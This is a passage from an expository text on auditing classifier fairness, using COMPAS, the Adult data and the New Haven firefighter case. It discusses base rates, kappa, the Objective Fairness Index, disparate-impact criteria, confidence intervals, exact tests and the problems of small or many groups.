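Real shifts in base rates also occur, and they affect some ratios more than others. If a group's base rate changes but the distribution of features among people with each label does not, a classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same, while its selection rate and predictive values change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows this in general and gives formulas for the changes. An auditor who compares selection rates with base rates therefore has to update both, whereas the expected error-rate ratio under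 group-blind guessing is always 1.

Current base rates are often unavailable, because the labels arrive only after two years or never. Biswas and Mukherjee describe a way to estimate them by solving the formula for the selection rate:

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If COMPAS flagged 55% of a new set of Black defendants, and its TPR and FPR for them were still 0.720 and 0.448, the estimated base rate would be 0.102/0.272 = 0.37. The estimate is sensitive to the selection rate when TPR − FPR is small. Here, a change of 1 percentage point in the selection rate moves the estimate by nearly 4 points.

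### Predictive value relative to chance

A COMPAS flag was correct 1.22 times as often as a random one for Black defendants and 1.50 times as often for white defendants. These figures are each group's predictive value divided by its base rate. Their ratio is 0.815, which favours white defendants, whereas the uncorrected ratio of 1.06 slightly favoured Black defendants.

The uncorrected ratio suits a judge who has to decide how far to trust a flag. According to *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group. An official deciding whether to keep the tool might instead ask what it adds for each group, and the corrected ratio comes closer to answering that.

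However, dividing by the base rate makes a perfect classifier look worse than COMPAS. Predictive value cannot exceed 100%, so the corrected figure cannot exceed 1/0.514 = 1.94 for Black defendants or 1/0.394 = 2.54 for white defendants. A perfect classifier would reach both maximums and have a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.815 for COMPAS.

One way round this is to measure how much of the distance between guessing and perfection the classifier covers:

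(PPV − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

This is 0.24 for Black defendants and 0.33 for white defendants, and it would be 1 in both groups for a perfect classifier. The flags still appear less informative about Black defendants.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the cut-off. COMPAS flagged 58.8% of Black defendants, more than the 51.4% who were arrested again, so about one flag in eight would have been wrong even if the scores had ranked everybody perfectly. It flagged 34.8% of white defendants, fewer than the 39.4% who were arrested again, so with a perfect ranking none of those flags would have been wrong. To separate the quality of the scores from the number of flags, the baseline has to flag as many people as the classifier does.

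### Matching the classifier's own selection rate

Žliobaitė (2015) gave an early statement of this idea in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, a workshop paper about classifiers trained to have equal acceptance rates. Žliobaitė argued that two classifiers that accept different shares of people have different baselines, so comparing their raw accuracy or raw gaps can mislead. As a classifier's cut-off approaches the point where it accepts everyone or no one, its accuracy approaches that of a guess and the gap between groups approaches 0, but the classifier has not become fairer because only the cut-off has moved.

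For accuracy, Žliobaitė recommends Cohen's kappa. If *A* is the classifier's accuracy and *R* is the expected accuracy of a random classifier with the same selection rate, kappa is

κ = (*A* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 on average for a random one, including one that accepts everybody. A random classifier with the same selection rate as COMPAS in each group would be right for 50.3% of Black and 53.2% of white defendants, while COMPAS was right for 63.8% and 67.0%. Kappa is therefore 0.27 for Black and 0.29 for white defendants, which is almost the same, whereas the comparison with the most accurate guess for each group made COMPAS look much better for Black defendants.

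The paper measures the gap in acceptance rates with the normalised difference, which Žliobaitė's survey also recommends. This is the gap divided by the largest gap possible at the same overall acceptance rate. Žliobaitė tested it on the Adult data, a standard dataset in which the label is whether a person has a high income. About two-thirds of the people are men, and 24.7% of everyone has a high income. If all the high earners were men, 36.6% of men and no women would have a high income, so the largest possible gap is 36.6 percentage points. The actual gap is 19.9 points, so the normalised difference is 54.4%.

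Žliobaitė then trained a logistic regression without the sex variable. The raw gap in its predictions was 17.6 points, smaller than in the data. But the model predicted a high income for only 20.1% of people, which lowers the largest possible gap to 29.5 points, so the normalised gap was 59.6%, larger than in the data. The ratio between the sexes also shows a larger disparity. These numbers imply that women had a high income 0.36 times as often as men in the data and 0.32 times as often in the predictions. A Naive Bayes classifier, also trained without the sex variable, had a raw gap of 10.9 points, little more than half the gap in the data, but its normalised gap was 51.3%, almost the same as in the data.

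The same calculation for COMPAS gives 0.29 for the flags and 0.16 for new arrests. COMPAS flagged slightly more people than were arrested again, but that hardly affects the comparison. The gap in its flags was still almost twice the gap in new arrests.

Žliobaitė's paper assumes that the labels are objectively correct, yet it takes a gap of 0 as the usual aim, which is an awkward combination. If the labels are correct, even a classifier that knows every answer has to make errors to reach 0. On the Adult data, it would have to predict wrongly for about 9% of people to equalise acceptance at 24.7%, and its kappa would fall from 1 to about 0.77. Somebody who believes the labels needs a separate reason to accept those errors, such as a legal duty or a wish to change the pattern.

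### The New Haven firefighters and the Objective Fairness Index

Some researchers use base rates without a random classifier. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) bases its measure on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision.

In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one was 0.54. Because the city had to promote from the highest scorers, no Black candidate would have been eligible for the open posts in either rank. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Nineteen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four.

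Briscoe and Gebremedhin argue that the selection-rate ratio leads to the wrong conclusion in such a case. If a city promotes nobody, every group has the same selection rate, but the people who earned a promotion don't get one. Their alternative, the Objective Fairness Index, compares groups by "marginal benefit", which is the share of a group that got the benefit minus the share that should have got it according to the labels. When the benefit is a positive prediction, this is the selection rate minus the base rate, or (FP − FN)/*n* for a group of *n* people. The index is one group's marginal benefit minus the other's. It runs from −2 to 2, and 0 means no bias.

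In their stylised version of the case, the small group has 6 candidates, 1 of them qualified, and the large group has 18, 7 of them qualified. If the employer follows the test, it promotes the qualified candidate from the small group and 8 candidates from the large group, one of them by mistake. The selection-rate ratio is 0.38, which suggests strong bias against the small group, but the index is only −0.06. If the employer discards the test and promotes no one, the ratio is undefined, and Briscoe and Gebremedhin count it as 1. The index is then 0.22 in favour of the small group, because a larger share of the large group was qualified and missed promotion.

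The index supports the same result as the judgment, but for a different reason. The Court held that before an employer takes race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability, it needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. It did not hold that a test with unequal results is fair if its results are correct. The majority also found no genuine dispute that the exams were job-related. The stylised version assumes an answer to whether they were by stipulating who was qualified, which an employer's records don't show.

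For COMPAS, Briscoe and Gebremedhin recode the positive label as "not a recidivist", so the benefit is being left alone. COMPAS left 41.2% of Black defendants unflagged, while 48.6% had no new arrest, a marginal benefit of −0.074. For white defendants the shares were 65.2% and 60.6%, a marginal benefit of +0.046. The index is −0.074 − 0.046 = −0.12. It also equals the 24.0-point gap in flagging rates minus the 12.1-point gap in base rates, with the sign reversed. Briscoe and Gebremedhin conclude that COMPAS is biased even if one accepts its labels.

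It is unclear how far from 0 the index must be to support that conclusion. Their widest tolerance is from −0.3 to 0.3, and both COMPAS and the discarded exam (at 0.22) are well inside it. They write that the tolerance should be narrower for predicting recidivism but do not say by how much.

The 0.3 comes from the standard deviation over all possible confusion matrices, each counted as equally likely, so it doesn't measure how large a gap would harm people. It also seems to be the standard deviation of the wrong quantity, since the paper's appendix derives 0.316 for the marginal benefit of a single group. The difference between two independent groups would have a standard deviation of about 0.45.

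An index of −0.12 would be hard to interpret even with a better tolerance. The court that flagged professional thieves and released amateurs applied one rule to everybody, yet its index is −0.16 against the mostly professional group, further from 0 than that of COMPAS. A single cut-off can therefore produce a nonzero index when the groups contain different mixes of people. A classifier that makes many errors can also have an index of 0, because false positives and false negatives cancel within each group. For example, a random classifier that flags each group at its base rate has an expected index of 0.

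The index is more useful for finding cases that a selection rate doesn't reveal. Briscoe and Gebremedhin trained a Naive Bayes classifier to predict employment from 393,236 census records in Georgia. It favoured Pacific Islanders over 7 of the 8 other groups by the selection-rate ratio, but over only 2 by the index, because Pacific Islanders' high rate of positive predictions was still low relative to their actual employment.

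### A false positive gap in proportion to risk

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, seek a middle way between requiring equal false positive rates and excusing any gap that accompanies a difference in risk. In their example, everyone in group A has a 51% probability of reoffending and everyone in group B has 49%. A court that flags people above 50% flags all of A and none of B, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. The scores are accurate and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but a difference of 2 percentage points in risk seems a poor reason for such a gap. A difference between 99% and 1% would seem a good one.

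Their criterion allows the gap in false positive rates to be at most a chosen multiple, λ, of the gap in risk:

FPR(A) − FPR(B) ≤ λ × [*r*(A) − *r*(B)]

Here *r* is the average estimated risk of the people in a group who turned out not to reoffend. Menghani and colleagues call *r* the "base rate", but the two numbers are different. For the mostly professional thieves, the base rate is 0.83 and *r* is 0.52. If group A's risk is not higher than group B's, its false positive rate is not allowed to be higher either. Justifying the gap would take a λ of 50 in the first example and just over 1 in the second.

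The value of λ depends on how bad each kind of outcome is:

λ = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) / cost of disparity

Menghani and colleagues propose finding the cost of disparity by asking policymakers to compare two systems. Suppose the first wrongly flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, an average of 30%, while the second wrongly flags the same share of both groups. If a policymaker would accept a rate of up to 35% in the second system to avoid the disparity, the researchers' formula makes the cost of disparity equal to the cost of a false positive. If a false negative has the same cost, λ is 2.

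Setting λ to 0 matches group-blind guessing: the criterion allows no excess false positives for group A, and such guessing produces none on average. Setting λ to 1 would match group-base-rate guessing if nobody could tell the members of a group apart. Everyone's estimated risk would then be their group's base rate, and the criterion would allow exactly the gap that this guessing produces.

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged 44.8% of Black defendants and 22.0% of everyone else. Menghani and colleagues found that COMPAS violated the criterion for any λ below 3, so the policymaker with a λ of 2 would reject it. The thieves' court meets the criterion once λ reaches 1.25. The criterion therefore ranks the court's rule as easier to defend than COMPAS, which fits intuition, while the Objective Fairness Index ranks them the other way.

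Menghani and colleagues reduced the gap in false positive rates by flagging Black defendants above an estimated risk of 0.5 and others above 0.4, instead of using 0.45 for everyone. The rates were then 34.3% and 32.5% respectively. The change spared some Black defendants a wrong flag, but it added wrong flags for about a tenth of the other defendants who did not reoffend.

With this method, a policymaker who sets λ after seeing the results can justify almost any gap. The estimated risks came from a model of re-arrest, so they carry over whatever is wrong with that label.

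### When the outcome is a burden and the label is suspect

Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group A but 50% in group B. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%, a ratio of 1.6. A tool that flags 40% of A and 25% of B matches the group-base-rate baseline, so its Objective Fairness Index is 0, even though members of A are 1.6 times as likely to be flagged and both groups reoffend at the same rate. Comparing the tool with group-blind guessing reveals the ratio of 1.6, which the court then has to explain.

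When the outcome is a burden, an overstated base rate makes extra flags look justified. An auditor therefore has reason to start from the group-blind baseline and adjust for base rates only as far as the evidence supports. If the true ratio of reoffending in Broward County were 1.15 instead of 1.31, the excess for COMPAS would be 1.47 instead of 1.29. For any true ratio between 1 and 1.31, the excess lies between 1.29 and 1.69, and publishing that range is more honest than choosing one end. The range could also extend below 1.29, since Fogliato and colleagues found that for some violent crimes the police were more likely to arrest white offenders.

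When a classifier allocates a benefit, the dangerous error is to underestimate a group's base rate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a second diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses alone. People who seldom see a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis, and Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients in the same health. Asian, Hispanic and Black patients had a higher true risk than white patients with the same score from this model. An auditor who calculated base rates from recorded diagnoses would expect too little screening for these groups, and would judge a model that underserved them to be proportionate.

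The researchers could detect the error because the survey had tested everyone's blood, including that of people who had never been diagnosed. Criminal justice has no equivalent test. Surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered can give a rough idea of how arrests relate to crime, but they cannot correct the labels of individual defendants.

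## Small samples, several groups and the comparison group

Ratios can mislead even when every label is right, because a rate measured on a few people depends heavily on chance. Suppose an employer selects 4 of 10 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another. The selection-rate ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, which is below four-fifths. Selecting one more person from the small group would raise the ratio to 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, which is above four-fifths.

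### A confidence interval for a ratio

A confidence interval shows how much a ratio could owe to chance. It treats the applicants as a sample and gives a range of true ratios that are compatible with the data. The usual calculation works on the natural logarithm of the ratio, so that a halving and a doubling count as equally large. If the employer selects *a* of *n* people in one group and *b* of *m* in the comparison group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the logarithm) is about

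√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

For the example, the standard error is √(1/4 − 1/10 + 1/60 − 1/100) = 0.396. The logarithm of 0.67 is −0.405, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −1.18 to 0.37. Converting back from logarithms gives ratios from 0.31 to 1.45. The small group's true selection rate could be less than a third of the other group's, or nearly one and a half times as high.

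Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the ten people in the small group, so a larger comparison group would hardly reduce it. If the employer had selected 40 of 100 instead of 4 of 10, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.89, which excludes equal rates but still allows a true ratio above 0.8.

Error rates are worse affected, because they cover only part of each group. COMPAS wrongly flagged 3 of the 8 Native American defendants who had no new arrest. The ratio to the white false positive rate is 1.60, with an interval from 0.65 to 3.93, and one wrong flag fewer would have made it 1.07. For Black defendants the ratio of 1.91 has an interval of 1.72 to 2.12. (In its worked analysis, Aequitas marks this gap as not statistically significant, which must be an error.)

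The formula is rough when the counts are small, and it fails if the employer selects nobody from a group, since 1/*a* is then undefined.

In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose an employer selects 49% of one group and 50% of another, with 100,000 people in each. The ratio is 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.971 to 0.989. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 8 times in a million, so the gap is almost certainly real, but it is only one person in 100. Raghavan and Kim warn that a significant result may reflect the size of the sample as much as discrimination, and some courts therefore also consider whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice.

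### The exact test

Courts have used Fisher's exact test, which compares the employer's decisions with a lottery. In the first example the employer selected 64 of 110 people. If it had drawn the 64 names from a hat, the number *k* from the group of ten would follow the hypergeometric distribution:

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(100, 64 − *k*) / C(110, 64)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The numerator is the number of draws with exactly *k* members of the small group, and the denominator is the number of possible draws.

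| Selected from the group of ten | Probability in a lottery | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.3% | 0.32 or less |
| 3 | 4.8% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 12.7% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 0.85 |
| 6 | 26.1% | 1.03 |
| 7 | 20.1% | 1.23 |
| 8 | 9.8% | 1.43 |
| 9 or 10 | 3.0% | 1.64 or more |

The chance of drawing four or fewer is 18.7%, which is the one-sided p-value. The usual two-sided p-value also counts outcomes in the other direction that are no more likely than the one observed. Here those are 8, 9 and 10, which bring the p-value to 0.32. In all the outcomes counted, one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the other's, so a fair lottery would fail the four-fifths test, against one group or the other, nearly a third of the time.

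The p-value is the probability that a lottery would produce a gap at least this large, not the probability that the employer was fair. The test also assumes that the number selected is fixed, which suits an employer with 64 posts better than a tool like COMPAS, which has no quota.

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10, and they call the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful. The exact test also gives the larger firm a lower p-value, but at about 0.14 it is still above the 10%, 5% and 1% cut-offs that courts use. The smaller firm's p-value is 1, because five jobs cannot be split between two equal groups more evenly than three and two.

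A high p-value is weak evidence of fairness when the group is small. With 64 people selected, a gap against the group of ten would be significant at the 5% level only if the employer had selected two or fewer of the ten. If the true selection rates were 40% and 60%, a sample this size would give a significant result only about one time in six.

### What the US agencies do about small numbers

EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the 1979 guidance from the agencies that issued the Uniform Guidelines, explains that significance tests often fail to confirm even large real differences in small samples, and that the agencies therefore rely mainly on the four-fifths rule. They calculate statistical significance mostly where an employer makes many selections.

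The guidance still excuses an employer when the numbers are very small. In one of its examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher (20% against 18.75%). The agencies generally consider it inappropriate to act on a gap that a single different choice would reverse. If the 19 jobs were assigned by lottery, Black applicants would get three or fewer 44% of the time.

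This one-person test does not clear the employer in the first example. If one selection moved to the small group, the rates would be 50% and 59%, so the small group would still be behind, although a lottery often produces a gap that large. A rule of thumb, a significance test and the one-person test can therefore lead to conflicting conclusions about the same few decisions.

If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the agencies consider results over a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Gathering enough results over time may be slow. Rates of 15% and 20% would have to continue for about 16 rounds of 20 Black and 80 white applicants before the confidence interval excluded 1. Combining different jobs is quicker, but it can hide disparities in the individual jobs, as the pymetrics audit showed.

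The guidance also has an example in the other direction, in which a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people nationwide. The ratio of the shares who remain eligible is 90/96 = 0.94, well within the rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and the ban disqualifies Hispanic applicants 2.5 times as often.

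### Sample size and the steps between possible rates

Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, studied how a group's size affects its scores. Small groups have few possible confusion matrices, so their scores move in jumps, and adding one person can change the distribution of scores considerably.

One of their data sets, on multiracial people's incomes, has an overall selection rate of about 0.23. A small group with exactly this true rate can still have a ratio below 0.8 when compared with a very large group that has the same rate. With five people in the small group, this happens only if the classifier selects none of them, which has a 27% chance. With six people, it also happens if the classifier selects one, because the group's rate is then 0.167 and the ratio is 0.72. The chance of a ratio below 0.8 is therefore 58%, so adding one person about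 doubles the risk of failing even though the classifier is the same.

The average selection rate over many samples is still 0.23 at any sample size. For selection rates, the "sample-size-induced bias" described by Briscoe and colleagues is mainly spread and these jumps. In their experiments, the problem was significant below 50 people and negligible near 100. That may be true of the average error in a rate, but it is too optimistic for a pass-or-fail test. In the same example, a group of 100 would have a ratio below 0.8 about one time in seven.

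Scores can also be undefined for small groups. A group has no true positive rate if nobody in it has a positive label, which is the case for 11 of the 286 possible confusion matrices for ten people. When positives are rare, the problem is more common than this count suggests. Ten people drawn at random from a population with a 10% base rate include no positives 35% of the time.

The paper proposes two remedies. The first, the MATCH test, calculates how often a sample of the group's size would get such a score if it had the reference group's rates. COMPAS flagged 12 of the 18 Native American defendants. If their true rate were the white rate of 34.8%, 12 or more flags would occur 0.6% of the time. So 18 people can be enough to detect a large gap, though the test treats the reference group's rate as known exactly.

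The second remedy, Cross-Prior Smoothing, adds a few imaginary people to the small group, with the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions as everybody outside it. Briscoe and colleagues tested it on ten groups in two data sets, including COMPAS, by drawing samples of 5 to 150 people a million times for each size. Smoothing brought the estimates closer to the full group's score on all 15 measures they tested.

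This works well for estimating a rate, but it can hide a disparity because it pulls every small group's rate towards the others. If we add ten imaginary people to the small group in the first example, selected at the other group's rate of 60%, its selection rate becomes (4 + 6)/20 = 50% and the ratio becomes 0.83. Even if the true rates were 40% and 60%, the employer would usually appear to pass.

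### Which group goes in the denominator

With more than two groups, an auditor also has to choose the comparison group. The table shows four choices for the COMPAS flags, using all six of the sheriff's categories.

| | People | Flagged | Over the highest rate | Over the largest group | Over white defendants | Over everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,696 | 58.8% | 0.88 | 1 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
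| White | 2,454 | 34.8% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Hispanic | 637 | 29.8% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Other | 377 | 21.0% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Asian | 32 | 25.0% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Native American | 18 | 66.7% | 1 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 1.45 |

The Uniform Guidelines divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as does the OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Here the group with the highest rate has only 18 people. If one fewer of them had been flagged, every other group's ratio would be 9% higher, and if two fewer had been flagged, Black defendants would be the comparison group. The highest observed rate is also more likely than the others to be high by chance, and chance affects small groups' rates the most.

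EEOC guidance limits this problem by requiring calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force or of the applicants. In the Broward County data, 0.25% of defendants were Native American and 0.44% were Asian. Without those two groups, the highest rate would be the rate for Black defendants, which is far more stable.

For a burden, the best-off group is the one with the lowest rate. Aequitas lets the user choose that group, the largest group or any other group as the comparison group. In these data, the group with the lowest rate is "other", a leftover category whose members may have little in common. The ratio to that group's rate is 1.66 for white defendants and 2.81 for Black defendants.

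Dividing by the largest group gives a stable denominator, but in Broward County the largest group is also one of the most often flagged. The auditor can instead choose a comparison group to answer a specific question, such as how Black defendants fared compared with white defendants. The auditor should choose the group before seeing the results, to avoid picking one that makes them look better.

The overall rate, which Yang and colleagues use, is the most stable, and it avoids the need to choose a comparison group. But it includes the group under study, which limits how large the ratio can be. Black defendants are 51% of the data, so the ratio of their selection rate to the overall rate could not exceed 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96, even if COMPAS had flagged nobody else.

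In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group with everybody outside it. They write that comparing with the whole population instead usually makes little difference, especially for small groups. The ratio for Native American defendants is 1.45 with either comparison, but the ratio for Black defendants is 1.28 against the whole population and 1.81 against everybody outside the group.

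### Why the smallest-to-largest ratio falls as groups are added

Dividing the lowest rate by the highest avoids having to choose a comparison group, but the result depends on how many groups there are. Even if every group has the same true rate, the observed rates vary by chance, and the lowest and highest of 20 rates will usually be further apart than those of two. The calculation below assumes that 5,000 people are split evenly into groups and that each group's true selection rate is 50%. It uses the average distance between the lowest and highest of a set of normally distributed values.

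| Groups | People in each | Typical smallest-to-largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.48 |

With 20 groups, a classifier that treats everybody alike would typically fail a four-fifths test. The ratio falls partly because the groups get smaller and partly because there are more of them. If every group had 250 people, the ratio would still fall from 0.93 with two groups to 0.79 with 20.

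For the six COMPAS groups, the observed ratio of the lowest to the highest flagging rate is 0.210/0.667 = 0.31. With groups of these sizes, random flagging at the overall rate of 46% would typically give a ratio of roughly 0.7, mostly because the two smallest groups have only 18 and 32 people. The disparity is far larger than chance would produce, but an auditor who compared the observed ratio with 1 instead of 0.7 would overstate it.

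Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups with known true rates, and averaged 1,000 simulations for each setting. Every summary they examined, including the largest-to-smallest ratio, the largest difference and the variance between groups, overstated the true disparity, and by more as the number of groups grew. A model might therefore look more unequal by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) also found that its estimates of unfairness were too high in small samples when there was little true unfairness.

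### Correcting for chance

Lum and colleagues correct the variance, because its error has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance between groups is the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances. For a rate *Y* measured on *n* people, the sampling variance is about *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*, so an analyst can calculate it for each group and subtract the mean from the observed variance. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true rate of 0.8 in each, the sampling variance is 0.0032. Without the correction, the groups would typically appear to differ from the average by almost 6 percentage points, when they do not differ at all.

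Confidence intervals need a second correction when they come from the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the statistic. The observed rates already contain chance variation and the redrawing adds more, so the analyst has to subtract nearly twice the sampling variance. In tests with 100 groups that all had the same true rate, 95% intervals without the second correction never contained the true variance of zero. When the true rates differed, they contained the true variance 60% to 68% of the time. With both corrections, the intervals contained the true variance between 93% and 99.7% of the time in every test.

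Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. An interval that includes zero does not show that the rates are equal, and Lum and colleagues caution that a small measured disparity does not make a system fair.

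The method corrects the variance but does not change the ratio. An auditor who needs a ratio can keep the real group sizes, assign the same number of flags at random many times, and compare the observed smallest-to-largest ratio with the simulated ones. This extends the exact test's random assignment to any number of groups.

### Groups within groups

The number of groups grows quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, which make 36 groups. The 18 Native American defendants would be spread over six of them.

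The US agencies did not require such comparisons. According to their guidance, a neutral procedure without adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have adverse impact on a subgroup. But it can. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so both ratios are 1, though Black women are selected at 0.67 times the rate of Black men and of white women.

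Ferrara and colleagues test the difference in selection rates for each subgroup with a method suited to the subgroup's size. The limits they find also apply to ratios, because a difference of zero and a ratio of one both mean equal rates. If any of the four counts (selected and not selected, inside and outside the subgroup) is below 30, they replace the usual large-sample formula with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

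No method can detect a disparity in a group that is too small. If a classifier rejects 90% of everybody, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before Ferrara and colleagues' test can show that the classifier disadvantages it. The probability that 35 random people would all be rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the threshold on each side of a two-sided 5% test. At the same overall rejection rate, the test would not detect a disadvantage if an employer rejected all 20 applicants from a subgroup.

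Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If 40 subgroups have no disparity and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about two will appear to have one, so the auditor needs a stricter level for each test.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines the subgroups into one number by averaging only the part of each disparity that chance cannot plausibly explain. A gap of 20 percentage points with an interval from 5 to 35 would count as 5, and a gap whose interval includes zero would count as zero. This keeps noise from accumulating as the number of groups grows, but it can understate real disparities. For example, a subgroup of 20 people whom an employer always rejects may add nothing to the average. An auditor using this measure should list the subgroups that were too small to test, with their counts, so that someone can recheck them when there are more data.
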